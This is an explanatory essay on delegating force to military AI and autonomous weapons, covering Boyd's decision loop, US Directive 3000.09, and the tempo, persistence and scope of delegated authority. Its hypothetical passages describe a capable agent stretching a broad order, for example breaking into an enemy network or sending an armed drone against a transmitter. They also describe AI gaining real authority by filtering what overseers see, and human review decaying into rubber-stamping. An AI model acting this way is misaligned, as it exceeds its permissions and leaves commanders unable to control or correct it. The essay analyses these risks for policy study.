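# Machine-Speed Warfare and the Delegation of Authority to Military AI

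## The decision loop and the ways force is delegated to machines

Machine-speed warfare is combat in which weapons and software act too fast for a person to review each action before it takes effect. Navies have faced a version of it since about 1980 because of anti-ship missiles. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second comes over a warship's radar horizon some 25 kilometres away, which leaves the crew less than a minute and a half to respond. If decoys and longer-range interceptors fail, the last defence is a gun such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that can hit the missile only in its final 1.5 kilometres or so. The missile covers that distance in five seconds, so an officer who needs ten seconds to look at a screen, recognise the threat and press a button would be too late. Crews therefore set the gun beforehand to an automatic mode in which it fires on its own.

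Some strategists argue that once an enemy lets machines observe, decide and act without waiting for people, a defender must give its own AI agents broad standing authority (advance permission for a whole class of actions) as well as faster reactions. The question is whether competition in speed justifies such broad authority or only the authority to react quickly.

### Boyd's loop

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who flew fighters in the Korean War and later taught air combat tactics. Boyd wanted to know why American F-86 Sabres did so well against the Soviet-built MiG-15, which climbed faster and flew higher. Part of his answer was that the Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view, and its powered controls let him change manoeuvres sooner, building a lead over several changes. In the 1970s Boyd expanded this into a general account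 of conflict, which he set out in papers and in *Patterns of Conflict*, a long slide briefing he gave repeatedly to officers and officials.

The decision loop, which soldiers also call the OODA loop, has four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot observes the other aircraft, then orients by fitting what he sees into what he already knows and expects, such as the other pilot's training, the limits of both aircraft and what worked last time. He decides on a manoeuvre and acts. His action changes the situation, so he observes again.

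Getting "inside" an enemy's loop means repeatedly finishing one's own cycle before he finishes his. Suppose one pilot needs three seconds per cycle and his opponent needs five. The faster pilot changes direction two seconds before the slower one makes his first move, and twice more before he makes his second, so the slower pilot keeps responding to positions his enemy has already left. Boyd expected the slower side to grow confused and then stop functioning as a fighting force, though readers dispute how much of his theory comes down to speed.

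A Phalanx mount runs the same cycle without a person in the loop. Its radar finds a contact, and its computer checks the contact's speed and heading to see whether it is closing on the ship. If the contact meets criteria that the crew and the manufacturer set in advance, the gun fires. The radar then tracks both the missile and the outgoing shells so that the mount can correct its aim. The human decision comes before the cycle starts, when someone switches the mount to automatic.

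### How commanders hand down force

Delegating force is much older than automation. No general approves every shot, and armed forces have developed several ways of granting permission in advance.

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where, against whom and how a force may use violence. They normally let each unit defend itself against an actual or imminent attack. Commanders then add permissions and prohibitions for the mission. For example, a patrol may fire on armed men who cross a certain line, nobody may use artillery near the hospital, and only the theatre commander may order a strike across the border. One set of rules can thus give a sergeant full discretion over one kind of act and none over another. Governments also tighten the rules in a crisis when they fear that a local clash will spread.

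Air defence units also work with a coarser setting, the weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire at aircraft positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. If an aircraft's transponder has failed and it answers no calls, a crew on hold or tight must leave it alone unless it attacks, but a crew on free may shoot it down. Moving from tight to free shifts the burden of proof, which saves the crew the time that identification would have taken without making the missiles or radar any faster.

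Commanders can also hand down a purpose and leave the method open. The German army made this doctrine in the nineteenth century, and the US Army now calls it mission command. Such an order might tell a lieutenant to keep a bridge out of enemy hands until noon so that the division can cross. She may dig in on the bridge, block the road that leads to it or attack the enemy's assembly area, and if the division crosses early, she can work out that the job is over. Her commander can allow this much latitude because they share years of training and a sense of which solutions would be absurd, and because she can be court-martialed for the result.

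### In, on and out of the loop

When a machine takes over part of the cycle, military writers describe what remains for the person by a position relative to the loop.

A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. The Javelin anti-tank missile works this way. A soldier picks out a tank through the sight, locks the missile on to it and fires. The missile then steers itself, so the soldier can run for cover, but it pursues only the tank the soldier chose.

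A human on the loop watches a machine that picks and attacks targets by itself, and can stop it. Phalanx in automatic mode is the standard example, because the crew can order it to hold fire. The veto's usefulness depends on how much time the crew has, and the missile described above leaves them very little.

When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves the individual attack or can veto it. Israel's Harpy, a small drone with a built-in warhead, comes close to this. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, searches for radar emissions, and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its library. The crew does not know beforehand which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one.

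These labels cover only the moment a weapon attacks a target. People made decisions about the Harpy long before then, when they loaded its library, chose the area and launched it. Two weapons can both have a human out of the loop and still differ greatly in how much their users decided beforehand.

### Automatic weapons and AI agents

Most weapons that fire by themselves today follow a fixed rule that specifies the trigger and the response in advance. Before a ship leaves port, an engineer can list the kinds of contact that will make its Phalanx gun fire, and the gun has only one response to any of them. A friendly aircraft can fit the criteria and be fired on by mistake, but the possible outcomes are few and knowable.

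An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, in most current examples a large language model. It receives a goal, breaks it into steps, carries them out with tools, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. The tools may be a web search, a code editor, or the controls of another machine. The agent therefore also runs a decision loop, but the person who starts it gives it a delegated objective instead of a trigger and a response. A delegated objective is an instruction that specifies a result and leaves the choice of means to the system.

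A commander might tell an agent to keep a port's radar network working through the night. The agent might restart a failed radar, divert power from one site to another or lock a suspicious user out of the network. If it had access to armed drones, it might also send one to destroy a transmitter that it took to be the source of interference. No one would have listed these options for it in advance. The order resembles the one the lieutenant received at the bridge, but the agent has no career, faces no court martial and may not recognize an absurd action as she would.

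A faster system does not necessarily have more latitude. An automated gun reacts in a fraction of a second and has almost none, while an AI agent may spend minutes composing a plan and have a lot. Forces can also combine them by having an agent assign targets to automatic weapons. The slower system then makes the broader choices and the faster one fires.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

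The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a revised version that took effect on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense explained the revision by changes in the world and within the department, and by its own requirement to reissue directives from time to time. (Since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records, the department has also used the name Department of War.)

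The Department of Defense currently defines an autonomous weapon system, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The first version, published in 2012, used the phrase "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time. Removing "human" did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

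A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, however simple its technology. Phalanx, designed in the 1970s, is an autonomous weapon by this standard. It belongs to a subclass, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets and even time the shot, but it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

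Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the words "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The same self-guiding munition can therefore fall into either class. It is semi-autonomous if an operator sees a column on a screen and sends the munition after that column, and autonomous if the operator sends it to destroy any tank of a given type that it meets in the valley.

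For both classes the department requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people, including some in the military, have taken this to mean that a person must approve each attack. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies contradicted him in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The department also does not ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the revised policy appeared. In a white paper of August 2018 the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the kind of war and even the function within a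 single weapon. On that reading, a commander can exercise the required judgment by deciding where, when and why to switch a system on.

Other governments have chosen different words. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states, not including Australia, jointly called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

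The US policy requires testing, limits on the time and area of an engagement, and a review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and one of the department's two technical under secretaries must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. So are operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. That second exemption fits Phalanx almost exactly. The department has therefore already accepted that a supervised, defensive weapon should fire where waiting for a person would most plainly mean losing the engagement. A weapon like Harpy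 would have to go through the full review.

AI agents fit these categories badly. The department's policy excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. An agent that defends a military network therefore falls outside it, and so, arguably, does an agent that draws up target lists for a person to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close part of this gap by treating the software kill chain, the programs that link finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds a more basic gap, which is that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means even as the Pentagon pushes to build AI into weapons.

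In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment". Trump asks for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to having a person on the loop than in it. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask what safeguards would accompany any change that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the definitions above are those of the 2023 text.

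Congress may meanwhile write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in the draft of the annual defence bill that it finished on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The senators tried to define the phrase, which had lacked a clear definition. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would ban the use of AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

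## Tempo, persistence and scope of delegated authority

A commander who switches a gun to automatic, or gives an AI agent a goal, decides how fast it may act, for how long, and on what. People often use the single word "autonomy" for all three, which makes it easy to mistake evidence that a defender needs speed for evidence that it also needs long-lasting and broad permission.

Tempo is how quickly a system may act after it detects something. Persistence is how long it may keep acting before a person must renew its permission. Scope is the range of targets, places, means and goals it may choose from. All three describe what a system is permitted to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. A gun that can fire half a second after detection, but must give its crew ten seconds to object, has a tempo of ten seconds.

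Tempo and persistence are both lengths of time, so one can always rank two systems on either. Scope is the set of all combinations of target, place, means and goal that a system may choose. One system's scope is clearly wider than another's only if it includes everything in the other's and something more. For example, if one drone may attack any military vehicle in a single valley and another may attack only radars but anywhere in the country, neither has the wider scope.

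Tempo, persistence and scope can each change independently, as a ship's close-in gun shows. Suppose the crew sets the gun to automatic for a five-minute alert and allows it to fire only at fast objects closing on the ship. Adding a ten-second pause for a veto changes only the tempo. Leaving the gun on automatic for a month-long passage changes only the persistence, and letting it fire at slow boats as well changes only the scope.

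### The four parts of scope

Scope needs to be divided further, because a system can have wide latitude in one respect and almost none in another. For example, a small interceptor drone guarding an ammunition depot might at first be authorized to use a net to catch reconnaissance drones above the depot's grounds, with the goal of stopping the drone in front of it.

The interceptor's commander could widen its authority by adding crewed helicopters to its targets, letting it chase intruders twenty kilometres out, over a town, or replacing its net with an explosive charge. She could also change its goal to ending enemy drone flights in the district, which would give it a reason to look for the people who launch them.

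Widening the goal has the least visible effect when the order is given, but possibly the greatest effect later. A system with a narrow goal stops once it has met it, while a system with a wide goal keeps looking for further steps, up to whatever limits remain on targets, places and means. A wide goal may do little harm if those limits hold, but if the commander has left them vague, the goal effectively sets them.

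The table compares five systems. The two software agents in it are general types and not particular products.

| System | Tempo | Persistence | Targets | Places | Means | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship gun | About a second | Minutes to hours, while the crew leaves it on automatic | Fast objects closing on the ship | The last 1.5 km or so around the ship | One gun | Hit the object |
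| Naval mine | Immediate | Months or years | Ships that fit its trigger setting | The spot where it lies | One explosion | Damage the ship |
| Radar-hunting munition (Harpy) | Seconds | Hours, until its fuel runs out | Radars that match its library | The search area its crew chose | Its own warhead | Destroy one radar |
| Staff-planning agent | Minutes or hours, and then an officer's approval | One planning task | Anything in the theatre | Anywhere the plan reaches | Drafts and recommendations | Whatever the commander asks for |
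| Cyber agent that may enter enemy networks | Seconds or less | Weeks or months | Any machine it links to an attack | Any network it can reach | Any software tool it has or can write | A result, such as stopping the attacks |

The gun and the mine are both fast and narrow in scope, and they differ mainly in how long they stay active. The planning agent has the widest goals of any system here except perhaps the cyber agent, but it can only write. Letting it send its target list straight to armed drones would make it a very different system, even if its goals and planning speed stayed the same. CSIS gives a similar reason for counting such software as a weapon. The cyber agent is the only system in the table that is fast, long-lasting and wide in scope, and competition in speed explains only the first of these features.

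### Earlier ways of classifying autonomy

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ranked the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. The version engineers usually quote has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

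The scale is a good guide to who has the final say over a single decision, and level 6 includes a limit on tempo. But the scale does not cover how many decisions the computer may make, for how long, or about what. For example, a naval mine and a toaster are both at level 10. Both work by simple switches with no person in the loop once they are on, but the mine is far more dangerous. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) uses a mine and a toaster to make this point.

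Ladders of autonomy remain popular. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) sets out five levels for military AI, from assistive software that gathers data and makes recommendations to systems that adapt and direct themselves "across complex environments". The mine does not fit any of these levels well. Nobody oversees it when it explodes, as at level 5, but it does not adapt or move. The levels are better at describing how people are affected. At the middle levels, Annett and Giordano expect operators to monitor passively and get used to the machine's actions. They also argue that a faster tempo leaves people less time to deliberate, and that human authority moves "upstream" into design and authorization. If they are right, the terms of the original permission matter more as the tempo rises, because people will have fewer chances to correct them later.

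Scharre and Horowitz, writing for the Center for a New American Security, gave up on a single scale, as the Pentagon's Defense Science Board had done in 2012. They described three dimensions that vary independently:

- the relationship between person and machine, meaning in, on or out of the loop
- the complexity of the machine, from a tripwire to a system that learns
- the type of function it performs, such as steering, tracking or choosing a target

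Describing delegated authority by its tempo, persistence and scope separates a machine's intelligence from its authority, which autonomy ladders tend to mix up. A household thermostat runs unsupervised for weeks, but it can only turn the heating on and off. Making it more intelligent would not by itself give it control of anything else in the house.

The three dimensions of autonomy leave out duration and most of scope. Scharre and Horowitz describe a semi-autonomous machine as one that works for some period and then waits for human input, but they do not make the length of that period a dimension. A Harpy that searches ten square kilometres for twenty minutes and one that searches a thousand square kilometres for a day would be the same on all three dimensions, because they would have the same relationship to their crews, the same electronics and the same function. In a later essay, Horowitz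 sorted autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems, which gives a rough sense of scale but no measure of time or area.

Lawyers and officials have paid more attention to time and area. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict. The treaty would limit the types of target that other autonomous weapons could attack and the duration, scale and area of their operations, and would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time, and the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves where necessary.

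The committee's proposal directly covers persistence, targets and places. It addresses tempo only by requiring timely intervention, which is barely possible with a close-in gun. It contains little about means and goals, presumably because a munition has one of each. It also does not cover software that advises human decision-makers, such as the planning agent in the table.

US policy has a similar clause with softer limits. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) found that the 2012 version of the directive limited only time, while the 2023 version added area and left room for other environmental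 and operational constraints.

The clause covers how long and where a weapon operates, and it makes stopping the default, but it sets no numerical limits. A weapon that hunts for a month over a whole province complies if its commander intended it to. The clause also does not apply to the longest-lasting systems in the table, because the department excludes mines and cyberspace capabilities from the policy.

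The rules on repeat reviews have a related gap. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Most of these are changes of scope, and the list does not include duration. A drone that passed its review with one-hour flights might later stay aloft for a week without a new review, unless officials decided that a week counted as a different operating environment.

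### What a system can do and what it may do

Researchers who study AI agents have their own measures of autonomy. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The best public models reached about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

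A 27-hour horizon measures a task by the hours a person would need, not by how long the model can keep operating. The model may finish the job in forty minutes, or run for two days and fail. A naval mine would score zero on METR's test, yet it may sink ships for years. The horizon also doesn't measure what a model is permitted to do. One model can sit in a chat window where it can change nothing outside the conversation, while an identical copy has the passwords to a military network.

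Military AI systems are often permitted to do less than they can do. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can find targets and run a whole mission by themselves. Tan reports, from a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, that an operator still had to approve each attack. A commander could remove that requirement without changing the hardware. Feng, McDonald and Zhang make the same distinction between permission and capability for civilian software in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, and argue that designers can choose the level independently of what the agent can do. As is usual with such scales, however, theirs does not cover how long or how widely an agent may act.

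A different approach is to measure how much permission people actually give, as Anthropic did for its coding agent in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than two fifths. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention, but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, so it is unclear how far this pattern would apply to officers with weapons. It does suggest that permission can widen through habit, without a formal decision.

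The more capable an agent is, the more actions it can find within the same permission. A weak agent ordered to keep a port's radars working may be able to do no more than restart a computer. If the radars are jammed, a stronger agent might read the same order as permission to break into the network that controls the jamming. An officer who relies on an agent's limited skill to keep it in bounds would have to reconsider the order after every software upgrade. Writing the limits into the order avoids this.

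### A permission that renews itself

The definition of persistence depends on a person renewing the permission. For example, a drone patrolling a border might be permitted to attack vehicles that cross it, with a permission that expires every hour and is renewed by software. An official might describe this as a one-hour limit, even though no person renews the permission.

As described, the hourly renewal only adds an entry to a log. It does not limit the drone's persistence as defined above, because the drone carries on without anyone doing anything. A practical way to find a system's persistence is to ask when it would stop if headquarters took no further action. This drone would stop when it ran out of power, or keep going indefinitely if automated stations recharged it. The renewal does not change the drone's scope either, since the drone may still attack the same vehicles in the same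 place.

How long the authority persists depends on how the permission is renewed. If the software renews it only after checking that no friendly patrol is in the area, the check narrows the scope for the coming hour but does not shorten persistence. If renewal depends on a radio signal that headquarters broadcasts continuously, the drone will stop within an hour of losing contact, but the design sets no limit while it stays in contact. Persistence is one hour only if an officer must approve each renewal.

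Even then, the officer may press the button 24 times a day out of habit, without looking at anything, and the persistence would formally still be an hour. Whether the renewal involves any judgment depends on what the officer sees and whether refusing is normal. Handing the renewals to a second AI agent would not help, because that agent would also be acting on a standing permission, and the sleeping-headquarters question would apply to the two agents together.

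The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines addressed a version of this problem. It allows a state to lay unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A mine therefore stops being a threat unless a person keeps control of it. Directive 3000.09 also makes stopping the default for engagements that run past their limits, whereas the self-renewing drone continues by default.

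### How long duration widens scope

Tempo, persistence and scope can be authorized separately, but their effects interact. The longer a system operates, the more situations it encounters, so a list of permitted targets that was safe at the start may not stay safe.

Suppose a mine cannot tell a certain kind of merchant ship from a warship, and that such ships pass over it on average once every 1,000 hours. If their arrivals are random, the chance that at least one comes within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/1000), which is about one in 12,000 over five minutes and 51 per cent over thirty days. The mine's reaction speed does not affect this chance. Covering twice the area with such mines has the same effect as leaving them live for twice as long, because either one doubles the expected number of encounters.

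The calculation assumes that the traffic stays the same, and in war it seldom does. Tan gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scouts had spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on that formation, but if the swarm now hunts for single tanks in the area, it selects its own targets, which may include tanks that never belonged to the formation. Its target has changed from a specific formation to a general type, which arguably makes the swarm an autonomous weapon rather than a semi-autonomous one.

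The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when, so the ICRC holds that she must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful. Her judgment must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, including any relevant changes she could reasonably foresee. She can more or less do this for a five-minute alert at sea, but for a six-month patrol she would have to foresee ceasefires, returning refugees and new shipping routes.

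How long a judgment that a target is lawful remains valid depends on the target. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature and is likely to remain one next month. A bridge, a lorry or a school may be one only because of its current military use, and the ICRC considers the signs of such use too subtle for a general target profile. People can change status in seconds by surrendering or being wounded.

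The weapon and the enemy can also change during a long deployment. Software that learns after activation may no longer behave the way its user expected when assessing it. An opponent who faces the same system for weeks can probe it to find out what triggers it, then imitate or avoid those triggers.

Existing practice has kept most of these problems small. The ICRC reports that armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons cannot move, and an operator supervises almost all of them. Mines are an exception. The first version of the ICRC's paper (2025) calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and says armed forces used them far less restrictively, with humanitarian consequences the ICRC considers unacceptable. Their triggers were as narrow as any in the table, but they stayed live after the armies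 had left and farmers had returned to the fields.

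## The argument for wider standing authority

Few advocates of wider standing authority make the whole case for it, but pieced together from several writers it has five premises:

1. The adversary will close its decision loop without people.
2. The side with the faster loop wins.
3. Human review cannot keep pace.
4. Fixed rules cannot replace that review, because the enemy adapts and jams the links over which people would send new instructions.
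5. Losing costs more than the errors of wide authority.

Premises 1 to 3, if true, give a defender a reason to let machines act without approval of each action. Because an attack may come at any hour, they also support leaving that permission in place for a long time. They don't settle how much the machines may decide, since ships' automatic guns already respond to fast attacks under narrow permissions. The case for broad scope rests on premise 4, which rules out relying on a list of triggers and responses instead. Premise 5 is the reason to accept the resulting mistakes.

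### Why a rival might take people out of the loop

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, make the fullest case for premise 1. They expect Russia and China to build "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, and machines can take the place of soldiers. Machines also won't take part in the coups that authoritarian rulers fear. Both governments fear an American lead too, so even leaders who share Western doubts about machines that kill would probably push ahead. Hill and Gerras add that moral objections have a dismal record of keeping terrible weapons out of use.

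These motives support different kinds of delegation. A shortage of recruits is a reason to automate many jobs, whether each job is narrow or broad. Fear of coups is a reason to move decisions from officers to machines, but a ruler who wants more control over his forces has little reason to let the machines choose their own aims. Fear of an American lead could push him to give machines broad authority, though mainly if he expects the United States to do the same.

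### Hyperwar

The best-known version of premise 2 comes from John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition. Their 2017 article "On Hyperwar", in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, revived a word once used for the many simultaneous theatres of the Second World War. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their book on the subject, defines hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the decision loop. People supply "broad, high-level inputs", and machines plan, fight and adapt, taking thousands of decisions without further instruction.

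On this account, speed lets a small force win locally. Suppose 100 attacking drones face 300 defenders spread evenly over ten sites. If the drones can gather at one site, strike and scatter before the other nine send help, they fight 100 against 30, and can then do the same at the next site. A human staff would take too long to work out where to mass, when to leave and how to avoid the counterattack. Allen later added a psychological effect closer to Boyd's ideas, arguing that a fast American decision loop would drive opponents towards "moral collapse" (talk summarized in *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain 2021).

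Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* records that he accepted that people could supervise the AI but thought a side that tried to intervene would lose. *Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) predicts that even a military that keeps people on the loop, as supervisors, will be defeated. The forecast concerns wars after 2030 and depends on artificial general intelligence, which Lacey defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do.

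Allen and Husain had a stake in their forecast. Allen joined the board of Husain's company, SparkCognition, in June 2016 (SparkCognition 2016), a year before the article appeared, and the company's own press published the book. A military that believed in hyperwar would need the kind of software SparkCognition sold. Yet in an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain warned that giving up too much human control too soon would compromise safety, while keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to faster enemies. He thought a person might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict.

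### Review that cannot keep pace

Premise 3 covers two difficulties, volume and delay. According to Lacey, an American targeting system called Maven made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes on average. An army can handle volume by assigning more reviewers, but delay is harder to reduce because ten officers do not read one screen ten times as fast as one officer.

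In a May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, the author argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the whole decision loop runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. The author begins with cyber defence, where attackers now exploit newly published flaws within hours and a mistake is less likely to kill anyone, and then moves to targeting.

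The argument for wider standing authority is mainly about what a human reviewer contributes. Repeating the machine's analysis would use up most of the time it saved, but without doing so she adds little. Suppose an AI system draws up a list of targets from intercepted signals, imagery and records of people's movements. An officer can remove an entry that looks absurd, but she cannot go through all the underlying data, so she cannot tell whether the system's analysis is sound.

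The essay's clearest illustration is a case without AI, in which Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain cloud systems for the US government. Pentagon rules kept foreigners out of those systems, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often approved changes they did not understand.

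Once review becomes rubber-stamping, the author concludes, a commander has "the worst of both options", because the reviewer slows the system down without making it safer. Economists similarly distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by choosing which options a manager sees, even while the manager keeps the right to sign off. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) therefore think that a request to approve a single strike reaches the human overseer far too late.

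A person can accept premise 3 and still reject wider delegation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also describes supervision that decays into rubber-stamping, and treats it as a danger of autonomy. The Cipher Brief author says a commander can either slow the system or narrow its scope until a person can review it properly, or admit that the system is autonomous and design its controls accordingly. The author also wants reversible and irreversible actions treated differently. Narrowing the system's authority is therefore one possible response to ineffective human review.

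### Fixed rules against an enemy who adapts

A commander could avoid the delay by deciding beforehand. An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, describes an arrangement in which a person sets the conditions and the system acts as soon as its confidence in a prediction crosses a preset threshold.

Premise 4 is that an intelligent enemy will defeat such rules. Suppose the drones guarding a convoy have orders to shoot down anything that approaches faster than 200 kilometres an hour. The enemy notices and sends slow drones instead. The convoy's commander would change the rule, but the enemy is jamming her radio, so the guard drones let the slow ones through. Guard drones with orders to protect the convoy might have identified the slow drones as a threat. Husain and Allen make part of this case when they list delay and jamming among the weaknesses of remotely piloted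 aircraft, and they expect autonomous swarms to adapt when they lose members.

The example is a good objection to a single unchanging rule but a weaker one to a bounded objective, such as an order to stop any uncrewed aircraft that comes within two kilometres of the convoy during the next three hours, by gunfire or jamming. Guards with that order could deal with slow drones but would have no authority to go looking for the people who launched them. Jamming is also a reason for caution, because a commander who cannot send new instructions cannot order a stop. A system that adapts also gives the enemy something else to attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists poisoned data and inputs designed to deceive the software among the ways an opponent can turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness.

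### The price of defeat

Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, state premise 5 in its strongest form. They expect AI agents to do much of the work of military planning, logistics and intelligence. They write that if adversaries adopt such agents first, the consequences are "existential for the West", and that the lost ground cannot be recovered once those adversaries reach artificial general intelligence. If defeat were permanent, almost any number of accidents along the way would be less harmful.

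Tadross and Strohmeyer disclose that they are executives at Scale AI, which does substantial business with the Defense Department, and have a commercial interest in the outcome. Alex Wang, then the company's chief executive, used stronger language in *The Economist*. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes him as foreseeing "AI agents at the helm" and a decisive victory before the weaker side understood what was happening.

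Yet Jensen and colleagues do not ask for the authority that premise 5 is supposed to justify. In most of their examples, agents draft, warn and recommend, and people decide, with a human on the loop. They want to replace a staff cycle of 24 to 72 hours. If an agent drafted a plan in one minute and an officer spent thirty minutes reading it, the cycle would still be more than forty times faster than a 24-hour one. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* even calls for a "permanent" design with people in or on the loop, so the gravest warnings about falling behind come from writers who would keep human review.

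### When waiting costs more than a mistake

A small expected-cost model shows how the premises fit together. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A commander should delegate a decision to a machine when

c × d > (p − q) × L

Here *c* is the loss from each minute of waiting, *d* is the delay in minutes before a person decides, *p* is the chance that the machine errs, *q* is the chance that the person errs, and *L* is the loss from an error. The left side is the total loss from waiting, and the right side is the loss from the extra errors that come from leaving the person out.

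The agent that keeps a port's radars running at night might face an attack in which each minute of delay carries a penalty of 2 points. The duty officer takes 5 minutes to respond, so the penalty for waiting is 10. The agent errs in 2 per cent of cases and the officer in 1.5 per cent, so p − q = 0.005. If the decision is whether to lock a suspicious user out of the network, the penalty for an error is 1,000 points, because a technician loses access at a bad moment. The agent's extra errors then add an average penalty of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 points, which is less than 10, so the commander should delegate. If the decision is whether to send an armed drone against a transmitter, an error might destroy a civilian radio mast, with a penalty of 10,000. The extra errors then add an average of 50 points, so the agent should refer the decision to the officer. Delegating and waiting are equally good when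 the penalty for an error is 2,000 points.

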